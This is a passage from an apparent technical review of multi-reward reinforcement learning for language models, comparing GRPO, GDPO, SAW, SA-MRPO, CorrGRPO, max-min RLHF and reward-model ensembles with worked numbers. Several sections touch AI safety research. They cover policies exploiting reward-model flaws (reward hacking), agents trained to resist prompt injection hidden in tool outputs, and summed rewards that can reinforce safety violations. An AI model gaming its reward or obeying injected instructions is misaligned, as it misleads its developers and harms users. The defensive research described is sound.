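Liu and colleagues trained the 7B model on 24,000 programming problems. With two rewards, one for the share of tests passed and one for a short answer that passes them all, GDPO raised the average pass rate over four benchmarks from 60.9 to 63.4 per cent, while the share of overlong answers stayed at about 12 per cent. When they added a third reward for running without errors, the pass rate was about 62 per cent either way, but GDPO reduced overlong answers from 15.5 to 12.1 per cent and programs with errors from 14.2 to 12.8 per cent.

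### When changing a weight has little effect

In the mathematics runs, both methods reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. As a remedy, Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on length for the 7B model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Reducing it to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 points, and not always upwards. The share increased clearly only at 0.25.

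Prompts that the policy can't solve yet are part of the explanation. Suppose all four answers in a group are wrong and two of them are short. With a weight of $w$ on the length reward, the totals are $w$, $w$, 0 and 0. GRPO's division cancels $w$, so the advantages are 0.87 and −0.87 whether $w$ is 1 or 0.25. GDPO keeps the weight, but the update still favours short wrong answers over long ones, because only the length reward differs within the group.

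Raising a penalty can fail in the same way. *TAP* (2026) trains agents that should check before taking a risky action. Even with the negative rewards multiplied by 4 or 8 under GRPO, most risky episodes ended in a violation and the agent still rarely checked. In a group of eight attempts, for example, the agent might act immediately and succeed in four (reward 1), check first and succeed in three (0.9, because checking carries a small penalty), and act and cause harm in one.

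| Attempt | Advantage if harm scores −1 | Advantage if harm scores −8 |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once, succeeds | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Checks first, succeeds | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Acts at once, causes harm | −2.47 | −2.47 |

The normalised value of a single outlier among eight cannot go below −2.47, however large the penalty. Checking also still scores slightly lower than acting at once. In groups where nothing goes wrong, the penalty has no effect, and training on those groups keeps pushing the policy away from checking.

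### Making the easy reward conditional

A more reliable fix is to pay the easy reward only when the hard one has reached some threshold $t$:

$$\tilde r_{\text{easy}} = \begin{cases} r_{\text{easy}} & \text{if } r_{\text{hard}} \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only for correct answers. In the group where all four answers are wrong, every reward is now zero, so the policy gets no reward for shortening them. For two yes-or-no rewards, the total is correctness plus the product of correctness and length, so it works like the products that OpenAI used for safety training.

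| DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

This is the only version that left the 7B model more accurate on AIME than before training. The effects of the weights also became more predictable, with lower weights on length steadily producing more overlong answers. However, the policy learns nothing about length from problems it always gets wrong, which fits the finding that 12.3 per cent of answers were overlong on AIME but only 1.4 per cent on MATH, an easier benchmark.

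The condition can also be something other than a second reward. Ye and colleagues reward their caption model for good language only if the caption's length, relative to a reference caption, lies between a lower and an upper bound. They needed both bounds because rambling can raise a caption's completeness score and leaving things out can raise its accuracy score. They argue that a penalty that grew steadily with the difference in length would pull captions to the reference length too early in training.

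### Noise from nearly mastered rewards

Most of these tests use yes-or-no rewards, which contain little noise. Learned rewards are noisier, so Li and colleagues leave out GRPO's division. In their test with one learned reward, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval of 48.7 per cent with the division and 52.6 per cent without it. Leaving it out made little difference on mathematics with yes-or-no rewards.

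*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) shows that because GDPO normalises each reward separately within the group, noise in a reward the policy has nearly maximised can outweigh a real difference in another. In the example below, the format scores are all close to 1 and differ only by chance, while the correctness scores vary a lot.

| Response | Format | Correctness | GRPO | GDPO, before the batch step |
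|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.03 | −0.06 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 1.72 |
| C | 0.95 | 0 | −0.86 | −0.83 |
| D | 0.95 | 0 | −0.86 | −0.83 |

Under GDPO, the most correct response gets a negative advantage because it was unlucky on format.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, measured how much a faulty reward can harm training. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics and set the length reward to zero for an arbitrary share of responses. GDPO's correctness score fell by 0.2 points when 10 per cent of responses were affected, and by 5.9 points, about half the gain from training, when 30 per cent were. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

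### Reducing the weight of mastered rewards

SAW, short for Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting, reduces the weight of a reward once it stops varying much. It measures variation by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, over the whole batch. Under GDPO, the weight on reward $k$ becomes

$$\omega_k = m\,\frac{\mathrm{CV}_k}{\sum_{l=1}^{m} \mathrm{CV}_l}, \qquad \mathrm{CV}_k = \frac{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(r_k)}{\mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(r_k)}$$

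A yes-or-no reward that 95 per cent of responses earn has a coefficient of variation of 0.23, and one that 5 per cent earn has 4.4, so their weights are 0.10 and 1.90. This weighting removes GDPO's symmetry between rare failures and rare successes. In the format example, A gets 2.17 and B gets 1.05 if the batch resembles the group.

He and colleagues repeated the tool-calling experiment with a newer version of the benchmark.

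| Training | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.55% | 36.27% |
| GRPO with SAW | 33.53% | 36.35% |
| GDPO | 33.82% | 35.58% |
| GDPO with SAW | 34.02% | 36.62% |

SAW added 0.2 points to GDPO's score for the smaller model and 1.0 for the larger. It also raised the score of Reddit summaries from 18.80 to 19.07 out of 20. These gains are small, and the averages are over four evaluations rather than several training runs. At 3B, plain GDPO scored below GRPO, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found. SAW adds less than 3 per cent to the training time.

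SAW suits learned rewards less well, because the mean depends on where zero is. Adding 8 to a reward with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 cuts its coefficient of variation from 0.5 to 0.1. Training a reward model on comparisons doesn't determine where its zero is, so SAW's weights would be partly arbitrary. He and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring rewards from the lowest one in the batch.

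Wang and colleagues avoid the mean by using the known limits of each reward. Let $s_k$ be the position of the batch average between the lowest possible reward (0) and the highest (1). Their method, SA-MRPO, multiplies GDPO's weight by the remaining room for improvement, raised to a power:

$$\tilde w_k = w_k\,(1 - s_k)^{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0$ this is GDPO. With $\gamma = 0.75$, a reward averaging 0.95 keeps about a tenth of its weight, and a reward averaging 0.05 keeps nearly all of it. In the format example, A again scores higher than B, 0.81 to 0.53.

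On mathematics, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons. The largest gain on AIME 2024 was from 11.5 to 16.5 per cent, for a 7B model with three rewards. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with several methods and averaged accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 2,212 |
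| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| GDPO with SAW's weights | 47.4% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma = 0.75$ | 49.9% | 856 |

At the same answer length, SA-MRPO's lead over SAW is within the variation between runs. Both clearly beat GDPO on accuracy, but their answers were about 75 per cent longer. GDPO with a smaller fixed weight on length might have reached a similar balance, but the comparison doesn't include it. In the corrupted-reward test, SA-MRPO lost 2.1 points and GDPO lost 5.9.

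The weighting also relies on the policy being able to reach the top of the scale. A reward stuck at 0.6 because the policy can't do any better still keeps a large weight. Nothing prevents the policy from getting worse at a skill it has mastered. On two of four coding benchmarks, models trained with SA-MRPO passed more tests than those trained with GDPO but also wrote more programs that failed to run, and on a third they did worse on both measures.

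### Correlated rewards

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, return to adding the rewards first and change only what GRPO divides by. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the covariances between its parts, so GRPO takes smaller steps when its rewards rise and fall together. But a reward with a wide range dominates that sum. In one of their examples, a single reward out of three supplies 91 per cent of it. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations $\rho_{kl}$, which don't depend on scale. With $R_j$ for the total reward of response $j$ and $\bar R$ for the group's mean total,

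$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \bar R}{\sqrt{\sum_{k}\sum_{l} \rho_{kl}} + \epsilon}$$

CorrGRPO still divides by the same number for every response to a prompt, so responses with equal totals still get equal advantages. It also gives the same advantages in the two cases that motivated GDPO. For totals of 0 and 1, only one reward varies, the root is 1, and the advantages are −0.5 and 0.5. For totals of 0 and 2, the rewards are perfectly correlated, the root is 2, and the advantages are again −0.5 and 0.5. The division changes only how much each prompt counts in the batch.

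Even so, it did better than GDPO on code. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models on 2,641 problems with seven rewards. Several of these rewards depend on one another, since a program must compile before it can run and run before it can pass tests. The table gives the average share of problems solved on four benchmarks.

| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
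| 1.5B | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3B | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7B | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

GDPO barely improves on GRPO here except at 7B, which suggests that collapsed totals were not the main problem. It is less clear why CorrGRPO helps. With seven rewards on small scales, its denominator is usually much larger than GRPO's, so part of the benefit may come from smaller updates. A weakness of the formula is that it produces enormous advantages when two rewards of different sizes are perfectly opposed within a group, because the correlations then add up to zero, leaving only the tiny $\epsilon$ in the denominator.

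Hu and colleagues also trained agents to finish a user's task while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs, with equal rewards for usefulness and security. On the InjecAgent benchmark, attacks succeeded against the 7B agent 13.5 per cent of the time after training with GRPO and 6.2 per cent after training with CorrGRPO. They did not test GDPO on this task.

### Trading safety for task success

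All these methods still add the rewards or their advantages together, so success on one can offset failure on another. Suppose one response in eight completes the task but breaks a safety rule, while the other seven fail the task but follow the rule. Under GDPO, the first response gets an advantage of 2.47 for the task and −2.47 for safety, which sum to zero. If it also scores highest on any third reward, its total advantage is positive and training makes the violation more likely.

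Reducing the weight of mastered rewards makes this worse. If 99 per cent of responses are safe, SA-MRPO with $\gamma = 0.75$ cuts the safety reward to about 3 per cent of its original weight, although the developer may care most about the 1 per cent of responses that are unsafe.

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, take safety out of the sum. They train an agent to talk with people who have dementia, using a simulated patient. Let $c_j$ be 1 if a separate judge finds a serious violation in conversation $j$ and 0 if not. The advantage is

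$$A_j = \begin{cases} A_j^{\text{perf}} & \text{if } c_j = 0 \\ -\lambda & \text{if } c_j = 1 \end{cases}$$

where $A_j^{\text{perf}}$ combines all the other rewards. No amount of task success can offset a violation. The veto also works when every conversation in a group breaks the rules. A normalised safety reward would then be zero for all of them, whereas the veto pushes all of them down. Song and colleagues say that a violation always scores below any safe conversation, but that holds only if $\lambda$ is large enough, since the other rewards can add up to as little as −5.

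They also replace the standard deviation with ranks, scaled from −1 to 1, and reward each turn for reducing the patient's distress or resistance. Claude Opus 4.7 judged the results on 200 test scenarios.

| Training | Quality of care (0 to 1) | Conversations with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.67 | 11.5% |
| GDPO | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| GDPO with the veto | 0.72 | 2.8% |
| Ranks and turn rewards, no veto | 0.82 | 6.8% |
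| Full method | 0.82 | 2.1% |

The veto cut violations by more than half in both comparisons. It slightly lowered quality with plain GDPO, probably by making the agent more cautious, but did not lower quality with the full method.

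## Max-min: training for the worst-served group or objective

Under a weighted sum, a large enough gain for one group or objective makes up for a loss to another. The max-min objective rules out that trade. It trains the policy to make the lowest of the m expected rewards as high as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{i=1,\dots,m}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_i(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

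This objective takes the minimum of rewards averaged over many responses, not the minimum for each response, so the policy may please one group on one prompt and another group on the next. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses it for groups of people with conflicting preferences. The objective comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, under which a society should maximise the welfare of its worst-off member.

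### What pooling does to a minority

Suppose 80 per cent of the comparisons come from a group that prefers A to B 90 per cent of the time, and the rest come from a group that prefers B to A just as often. In the pooled data A wins 74 per cent of the time, so a single reward model scores A 1.05 higher than B. The gap would be 2.20 on the majority's data alone and −2.20 on the minority's. Including the minority's data narrows the gap, but the model still favours A, the response the minority usually rejects.

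Chakraborty and colleagues turn this into what they call an impossibility result. Let $\eta_u$ be group $u$'s share of the feedback, and let $\varepsilon$ measure how much further its preferences are from some other group's than any third group's are. Their proof shows that when group $u$ gets the single-reward policy instead of the ideal policy for its own reward, it loses at least a constant times $\varepsilon^2(1-\eta_u)^2$ in reward. (The theorem as printed leaves out the squares, but the step before it needs them.) So the guaranteed loss is larger for groups that are small or unusual.

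The proof makes several assumptions:

- The reward is linear in features of bounded size, and those features vary in every direction.
- There is unlimited data, and some single reward reproduces the pooled preferences exactly.
- The policy gives every response at least some fixed minimum probability.
- One group is uniquely far from the rest.

The second assumption is doubtful, because a mixture of Bradley-Terry models is generally not a Bradley-Terry model, but few would dispute the conclusion. The bigger limitation is that the theorem compares the single-reward policy with one tailored to the group. When two groups disagree, no shared policy can match the tailored policies for both, and that includes a max-min policy. The theorem gives a reason to ask who bears the loss, but it doesn't show that max-min is the right way to divide it.

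Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tried to isolate the effect of pooling. They simulated 971 comparisons by 60 raters in three groups of 20, which preferred concise, detailed and technical answers respectively. One pooled reward model correctly predicted 46.9 per cent of held-out raters' choices. Three models, fitted after an algorithm sorted the raters into clusters, predicted 67.9 per cent. The gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

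Gopinadh and colleagues describe the best-predicted group as the majority, but all three groups are the same size, so the experiment can't show what happens to a small group. It does show that conflicting preferences can cancel out. A coin flip would get 50 per cent, so the pooled model had learned almost nothing that carried over to new raters. They did not train a policy.

### Finding the groups and raising the lowest

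Preference datasets rarely say which group an annotator belongs to. Chakraborty and colleagues infer it with a version of expectation-maximisation, a method that alternates between guessing hidden labels and fitting a model to the guesses. It needs a record of which annotator made each comparison, and the developer must choose m in advance. Starting from m reward models, it repeats two steps:

1. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that makes all of that annotator's choices together most probable.
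2. It refits each reward model, with the Bradley-Terry loss, to the comparisons of the annotators now assigned to it.

If one model gives an annotator's three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, the product is 0.22. If a second model gives the same choices probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the product is 0.27, so the annotator joins the second group, even though the first model gives a higher probability to two of the three choices.

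At each iteration of the policy step, the algorithm estimates every group's average reward under the current policy, picks the group with the lowest average, and makes a PPO update on that group's reward alone, with the usual KL penalty.

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews. In 80 per cent of the preference data the more positive review was preferred, and in the other 20 per cent the shorter one was. A policy trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews that did not reflect the preference for brevity, while the max-min policy wrote reviews that were both positive and short. This is a fairly easy case, since a short review can also be positive.

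The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating annotators with opposite preferences. In one pair of groups, the first preferred answers that a primary-school pupil could follow, and the second preferred answers that only a PhD student in the field could. With equal numbers of annotators, a single reward model predicted 66.8 per cent of the first group's choices and 70.4 per cent of the second's. Accuracy on the second group fell to 48.8 per cent when the first was twice as large, and to 42.0 per cent when it was ten times as large. The sorting procedure, run on 60 annotators from two equal groups, assigned every annotator to the correct group after four rounds.

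The next table gives the trained policies' win rates against the original Tulu2-7B, as judged by GPT-4 for each group's taste.

| Tastes of the two groups | Max-min | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil / PhD student | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| Concise / informative | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

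Max-min has the highest win rate for the worse-served group in every row. However, it appears to have trained on equal groups, so the fair comparison is with the middle column. Against that column, it leads by 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 points for the worse-served group. The test used 50 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 7 points. It is also strange that one policy improved at both friendly and unfriendly answers. GPT-4 may have partly rewarded general quality, regardless of which preference it was told to apply.

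### A weighted sum with an adversary's weights

The lowest of m numbers is also the smallest weighted average anyone can make from them, because the way to make the average small is to put all the weight on the lowest. Writing $J_i(\pi)$ for group $i$'s expected reward,

$$\min_i J_i(\pi) = \min_{\lambda} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i J_i(\pi), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

Max-min training is therefore a game in which the developer chooses a policy and an adversary chooses the weights. The objective is linear in the weights and concave in the policy. In their work on MPO, the method that multiplies the probabilities of finished models, Wang and colleagues use a classical theorem of Sion's to show that the order of play then makes no difference:

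$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\lambda}\Big[\sum_i \lambda_i J_i(\pi) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big] \;=\; \min_{\lambda}\max_{\pi}\Big[\sum_i \lambda_i J_i(\pi) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big]$$

On the right-hand side, the inner problem is ordinary RLHF on a weighted sum. Its best achievable value is

$$V(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x \log \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\sum_i \lambda_i r_i(x,y)/\beta}$$

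and the adversary looks for the weights that make $V$ smallest. The slope of $V$ with respect to $\lambda_i$ is group $i$'s expected reward under the best policy for those weights. At the adversary's best choice, then, all the groups with positive weight have the same expected reward, and any group with zero weight has at least as much. That equality is where the fairness comes from.

Training can be unstable for the same reason. Suppose group 1 gives response A a reward of 4 and B a reward of 0, while group 2 gives A 0 and B 2. If the policy answers A with probability $p$, the groups' average rewards are $4p$ and $2(1-p)$, which are equal when $p$ is one third. With a reference model that answers A half the time and $\beta = 1$, the adversary's weight on group 1 that produces this share is 0.22. Raising the weight by 0.1 would move the share of A from 33 to 48 per cent. With $\beta = 0.1$,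 the required weight is 0.32, and the same increase would move the share of A from 33 to 99.5 per cent.

The algorithm of Chakraborty and colleagues never settles on such weights. It puts all the weight on whichever group currently scores lowest, so near the balance point it alternates between pushing towards A and towards B. Small steps keep these swings small. The theorem also assumes that the policy can be any distribution over responses, so it doesn't guarantee that a neural network trained by PPO will find the balance point.

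### Whose reward is the lowest?

Identifying the worst-off group requires comparing rewards between groups, but comparison data fix neither a zero nor a common unit for those rewards. Adding a constant to one group's rewards doesn't change which policy maximizes a weighted sum, but it can change the max-min policy. In the example above, adding 1 to both of group 1's rewards makes that group look better off, and (without the KL penalty) the share of A falls from a third to a sixth.

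Wang and colleagues give an extreme case in which one reward is lower than the others on every response, so the max-min policy depends almost entirely on that reward. They mention two existing remedies and use a third, from the original DPO paper. It subtracts $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta}]$ from each reward, which removes any term that depends only on the prompt. After that, no reward can be higher than another on every response. For the same two groups at $\beta = 1$, the three remedies give three different policies.

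| Normalisation of each group's reward | Share of A |
|---|---|
| Subtract the reward of the worst response | 33% |
| Subtract the reference model's mean, divide by the standard deviation | 50% |
| The normalisation used in MPO | 65% |

In the first row, group 1's wide range of rewards makes it look well off, so the policy leans towards group 2. MPO's normalisation has the opposite effect. MPO's objective is equivalent to minimising the policy's largest KL divergence from any group's ideal policy. Group 1's ideal policy answers A 98 per cent of the time, and group 2's does so 12 per cent of the time. Group 1's is further from an even split, so the compromise moves towards A. I don't see how a developer could tell from the comparisons which row is right.

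A group with weak or noisy preferences can also lower everyone else's reward. Suppose nine groups prefer A by one point, and a tenth prefers B by 0.1, which means it chooses B 52.5 per cent of the time. If each group's worse response counts as zero, the max-min policy without a KL penalty answers A only 9 per cent of the time. Each of the nine groups gets an average reward of 0.09 instead of a possible 1, so that the tenth can also get 0.09. If zero is instead each group's average reward under a reference model that answers A half the time, the policy stays at 50 per cent, because any move towards A lowers the tenth group's reward.

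Group-robust DPO (Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) has a similar weakness. (They abbreviate it to GRPO, but it is unrelated to Group Relative Policy Optimization.) *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) describes it as training on preference pairs without a reward model, minimising the worst group's loss, and updating the groups' weights according to their losses. Using losses avoids the arbitrary zero. But if a group's labellers agree only 60 per cent of the time on each pair, no policy can get its average loss below 0.673, and an untrained policy starts at 0.693. A group that agrees 95 per cent of the time can get down to 0.199. Once the second group's loss falls below 0.673, the noisy group has the highest loss whatever the policy does, and the weight shifts to it. A variant in the same work corrects for unequal group sizes, which doesn't help with this.

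### Small groups have poor reward models

Max-min training can only protect a group if that group's reward model is roughly right, and a small group supplies few comparisons to learn from. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. They found that max-min training brought the two groups close to parity only when the minority reached about 20 per cent.

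Their remedy is to let the groups share most of the reward model:

$$r_i(x,y) = \phi(x,y)^\top B\, w_i$$

As before, $\phi(x,y)$ is the list of features. The K columns of the matrix $B$ (K here is the number of traits) represent traits that people may care about, such as brevity or correctness, and are fitted using all the comparisons. Each group has its own weights $w_i$, which are non-negative and add up to one. In practice, this means adding one shared linear layer to the network and one output per group. If a minority supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, fitting its reward separately would use only those 100. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, much like pessimistic maximum likelihood.

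They tested this on film reviews with GPT-2 and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. For the reviews, the majority wanted brevity, while the minority mainly wanted positive sentiment, with some brevity. For mathematics, both groups gave correctness a weight of 20 per cent. The majority gave the other 80 per cent to brevity, and the minority gave it to step-by-step explanation. The table shows the minority's average score, out of 1.

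| Minority share | Reviews, separate rewards | Reviews, shared | Maths, separate rewards | Maths, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| Max-min on the true rewards | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

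Sharing helps a lot when the minority is tiny. On mathematics, it does worse than separate rewards once the minority reaches 15 per cent, perhaps because a minority with enough data of its own loses more from the majority's influence than it gains. But separate rewards served a 5 per cent minority much worse than a 1 per cent one there, so differences between training runs may account for part of the pattern. The last row suggests that errors in the reward models harm the minority more than the choice between the two methods does.

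Mukherjee and colleagues give an error bound for every group's reward that shrinks as the whole dataset grows, however small the group is. This bound is too strong. Taken literally, it would cover a group that had supplied no comparisons, and nobody could know that group's weights $w_i$. The shared traits can be learned from everyone's comparisons, but each group's weights have to be learned from its own.

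They also calculate how much data it takes to identify the worst-off group, a requirement that ordinary RLHF doesn't have. The number of comparisons needed grows as one over the fourth power of the gap in entropy between groups, where entropy measures how varied a policy's responses are. Halving the gap therefore means 16 times as much data. Their proof treats the group with the lowest reward as the group whose ideal policy has the highest entropy. These aren't always the same group, since adding a constant to one group's reward can change which group is lowest without changing any group's ideal policy. Still, when two groups are nearly tied for last place, it must take a lot of data to tell them apart.

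### Softer versions of the minimum

A developer can move gradually from the average to the minimum. Park and colleagues proposed a formula in 2024 with a single dial, $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha(r_1,\dots,r_m) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m e^{\alpha r_i}\Big)$$

For rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, it gives nearly the average, 0.6, when $\alpha$ is close to zero. It gives 0.47 at $\alpha = -5$ and 0.35 at $\alpha = -20$, and approaches the minimum of 0.3 as $\alpha$ falls further. Positive values of $\alpha$ give more weight to the best-served group.

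Two studies compared such rules in a federated setting, where each group keeps its preference data private and sends only rewards to a central server. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, trained Gemma-2B to predict how people in different countries answer survey questions, treating each country as a group. Their minimum rule uses the lowest group reward on each question rather than the lowest group average, so it is stricter than max-min. They also tested an adaptive rule that gives more weight to groups whose rewards have been low so far.

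The results do not show that any one rule is best. When the model ranked the possible answers and was trained on a score for getting the ranks right (the Borda score), the worst-served country scored 0.47 with plain averaging, 0.45 with the adaptive rule and 0.44 with the minimum. Even the maximum, which rewards the model only for the best-served country's score, gave 0.45. The paper's text reports a worst-country score of about 0.61 for the adaptive rule, but in the results table 0.61 is its average over countries.

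In APPA, the follow-up, the adaptive rule keeps a running average $h_i$ of each group's rewards and sets the group's weight in proportion to $e^{(1-h_i)/0.1}$. A group that is 0.1 behind another gets 2.7 times the weight. The rule then combines the weighted rewards with a formula like Park's. Since all the weights and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the result is close to an ordinary weighted sum. This makes the rule a milder adversary that gives more weight to the groups with the lowest rewards but always gives the others some. When the groups' rewards are almost equal, the rule switches to a plain average.

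The next table shows results for ranking answers on a global survey and on a survey of American demographic groups. Each cell gives the score of the worst-served group, with the average over groups in brackets.

| Survey and model | Average | Minimum | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global, Gemma-2-2B | 0.359 (0.469) | 0.420 (0.475) | 0.461 (0.511) |
| Global, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.417 (0.526) | 0.431 (0.451) | 0.487 (0.536) |
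| Global, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.353 (0.416) | 0.409 (0.422) | 0.429 (0.442) |
| American, Gemma-2-2B | 0.309 (0.518) | 0.312 (0.500) | 0.315 (0.503) |
| American, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.270 (0.475) | 0.294 (0.434) | 0.285 (0.499) |
| American, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.210 (0.424) | 0.237 (0.428) | 0.230 (0.450) |

The minimum did better than averaging for the worst-served group in every row, but it lowered the average in three of the six rows, by up to 0.075. The adaptive rule usually did better than both, although the minimum did slightly better for the worst-served American group with two of the models.

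Taking the minimum helped much less when the task was to predict what share of people would choose each answer. On the global survey, the worst-served country scored 0.812 with averaging and 0.808 with the minimum for Gemma, and 0.802 and 0.801 for Llama. For Qwen on the American survey, the minimum gave a higher average score than the adaptive rule, 0.823 against 0.780.

These tests avoid the hardest problem with max-min, which is making rewards comparable across groups, because every reward measures how close the model's answer is to the group's predicted answers on the same scale from 0 to 1. Srewa and colleagues note in the earlier study that the global survey may also be a relatively easy case, with less conflict between groups than elsewhere. Each group also calculates its own rewards, so a group could get more weight by reporting lower ones.

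### Finding the weights after training

MPO balances the objectives after reinforcement learning (or DPO). The developer first trains one model per objective. Multiplying the models' probabilities then replaces training on a weighted sum, so the algorithm only has to find the adversary's m weights. It starts with equal weights, samples responses from the reference model and estimates the slope of $V$ for each objective. It then multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta\,\times\,\text{slope}}$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and rescales the weights so that they add up to one. Averaging the weights over all the steps reduces their fluctuations.

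Wang and colleagues tested this with Qwen 2.5-7B and three objectives. The table shows win rates against the starting model at $\beta = 0.5$, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges.

| Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged parameters (Rewarded Soups) | 51.9% | 53.7% | 50.0% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 46.1% | 53.8% | 54.8% |
| MPO | 54.9% | 53.1% | 57.1% |

MaxMin-RLHF made the model less helpful than it was before training, which the objective should prevent. This is probably because the rewards it trained on did not match the judges' opinions well. It used three public reward models, whereas MPO's component models learned directly from preference data with DPO, so the difference in their results can't be attributed to the method alone. With a weaker KL penalty ($\beta = 0.1$), all three methods fell below 50 per cent on helpfulness, and MPO was the best at 46.3 per cent.

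In that second setting, MPO's weight on the humorous model fell to about zero. The harmless model already scored well on humour, so humour was never the lowest-scoring objective. The developer still has to train the humorous model before finding out that it isn't needed. Adding another objective later means searching for the weights again.

### The lowest score in an ensemble

Developers also take the minimum over several reward models that all measure the same thing, to limit over-optimisation rather than to protect a group. Reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds make partly different mistakes, so a response that exploits a mistake in one will probably get an ordinary score from the others.

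Suppose five reward models score an honest answer at 2.0, 1.8, 1.7, 2.1 and 1.9, and a response that exploits a flaw in the first model at 7.0, 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1. The exploiting response has the higher average, 2.24 against 1.90, but it loses when responses are compared by their lowest score, 0.9 against 1.7. Any training method can use this minimum because it is computed separately for each response.

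Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this using a large reward model in place of human judgement. They compared the ensemble's minimum with a softer rule, its average minus a multiple of its variance. When they picked the best of many sampled responses, both rules practically eliminated over-optimisation, and the chosen responses scored up to 70 per cent better than with a single reward model. This held even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With PPO, the ensembles always reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing performance.

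Later that year, Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles beat single reward models, and that they worked better when the members differed from the start of pretraining instead of only in the final stage. But the ensembles did not stop the policy from exploiting mistakes that all the members shared. If every reward model overrates answers formatted as lists, the lowest score is too high, and the policy still learns to write lists.

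## The methods compared on the same data

Most of the experiments so far changed the data, the base model and the method together. Two studies from NVIDIA held more of these fixed. One collected ratings and comparisons of the same responses and trained reward models on each type of data. The other trained the same base model with SteerLM 2.0, DPO and PPO, all guided by ratings of the same responses.

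### Ratings against comparisons

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) showed annotators a prompt with two responses. The annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on the five HelpSteer attributes, then picked the better response and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both responses as invalid but could not declare a tie. Three to five people labelled each pair. The researchers averaged the three most similar preferences and dropped pairs where even those three disagreed widely or averaged about zero. That left 6,766 pairs for training.

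The two kinds of label mostly agree, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But in 45.5 per cent of pairs where both responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them. Comparisons therefore pick up small differences that a five-point scale misses.

The regression models learned to predict the ratings. For the comparisons, the researchers tried three losses. Let $d$ be the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the other, and let $m_s$ be the strength of the preference (1, 2 or 3):

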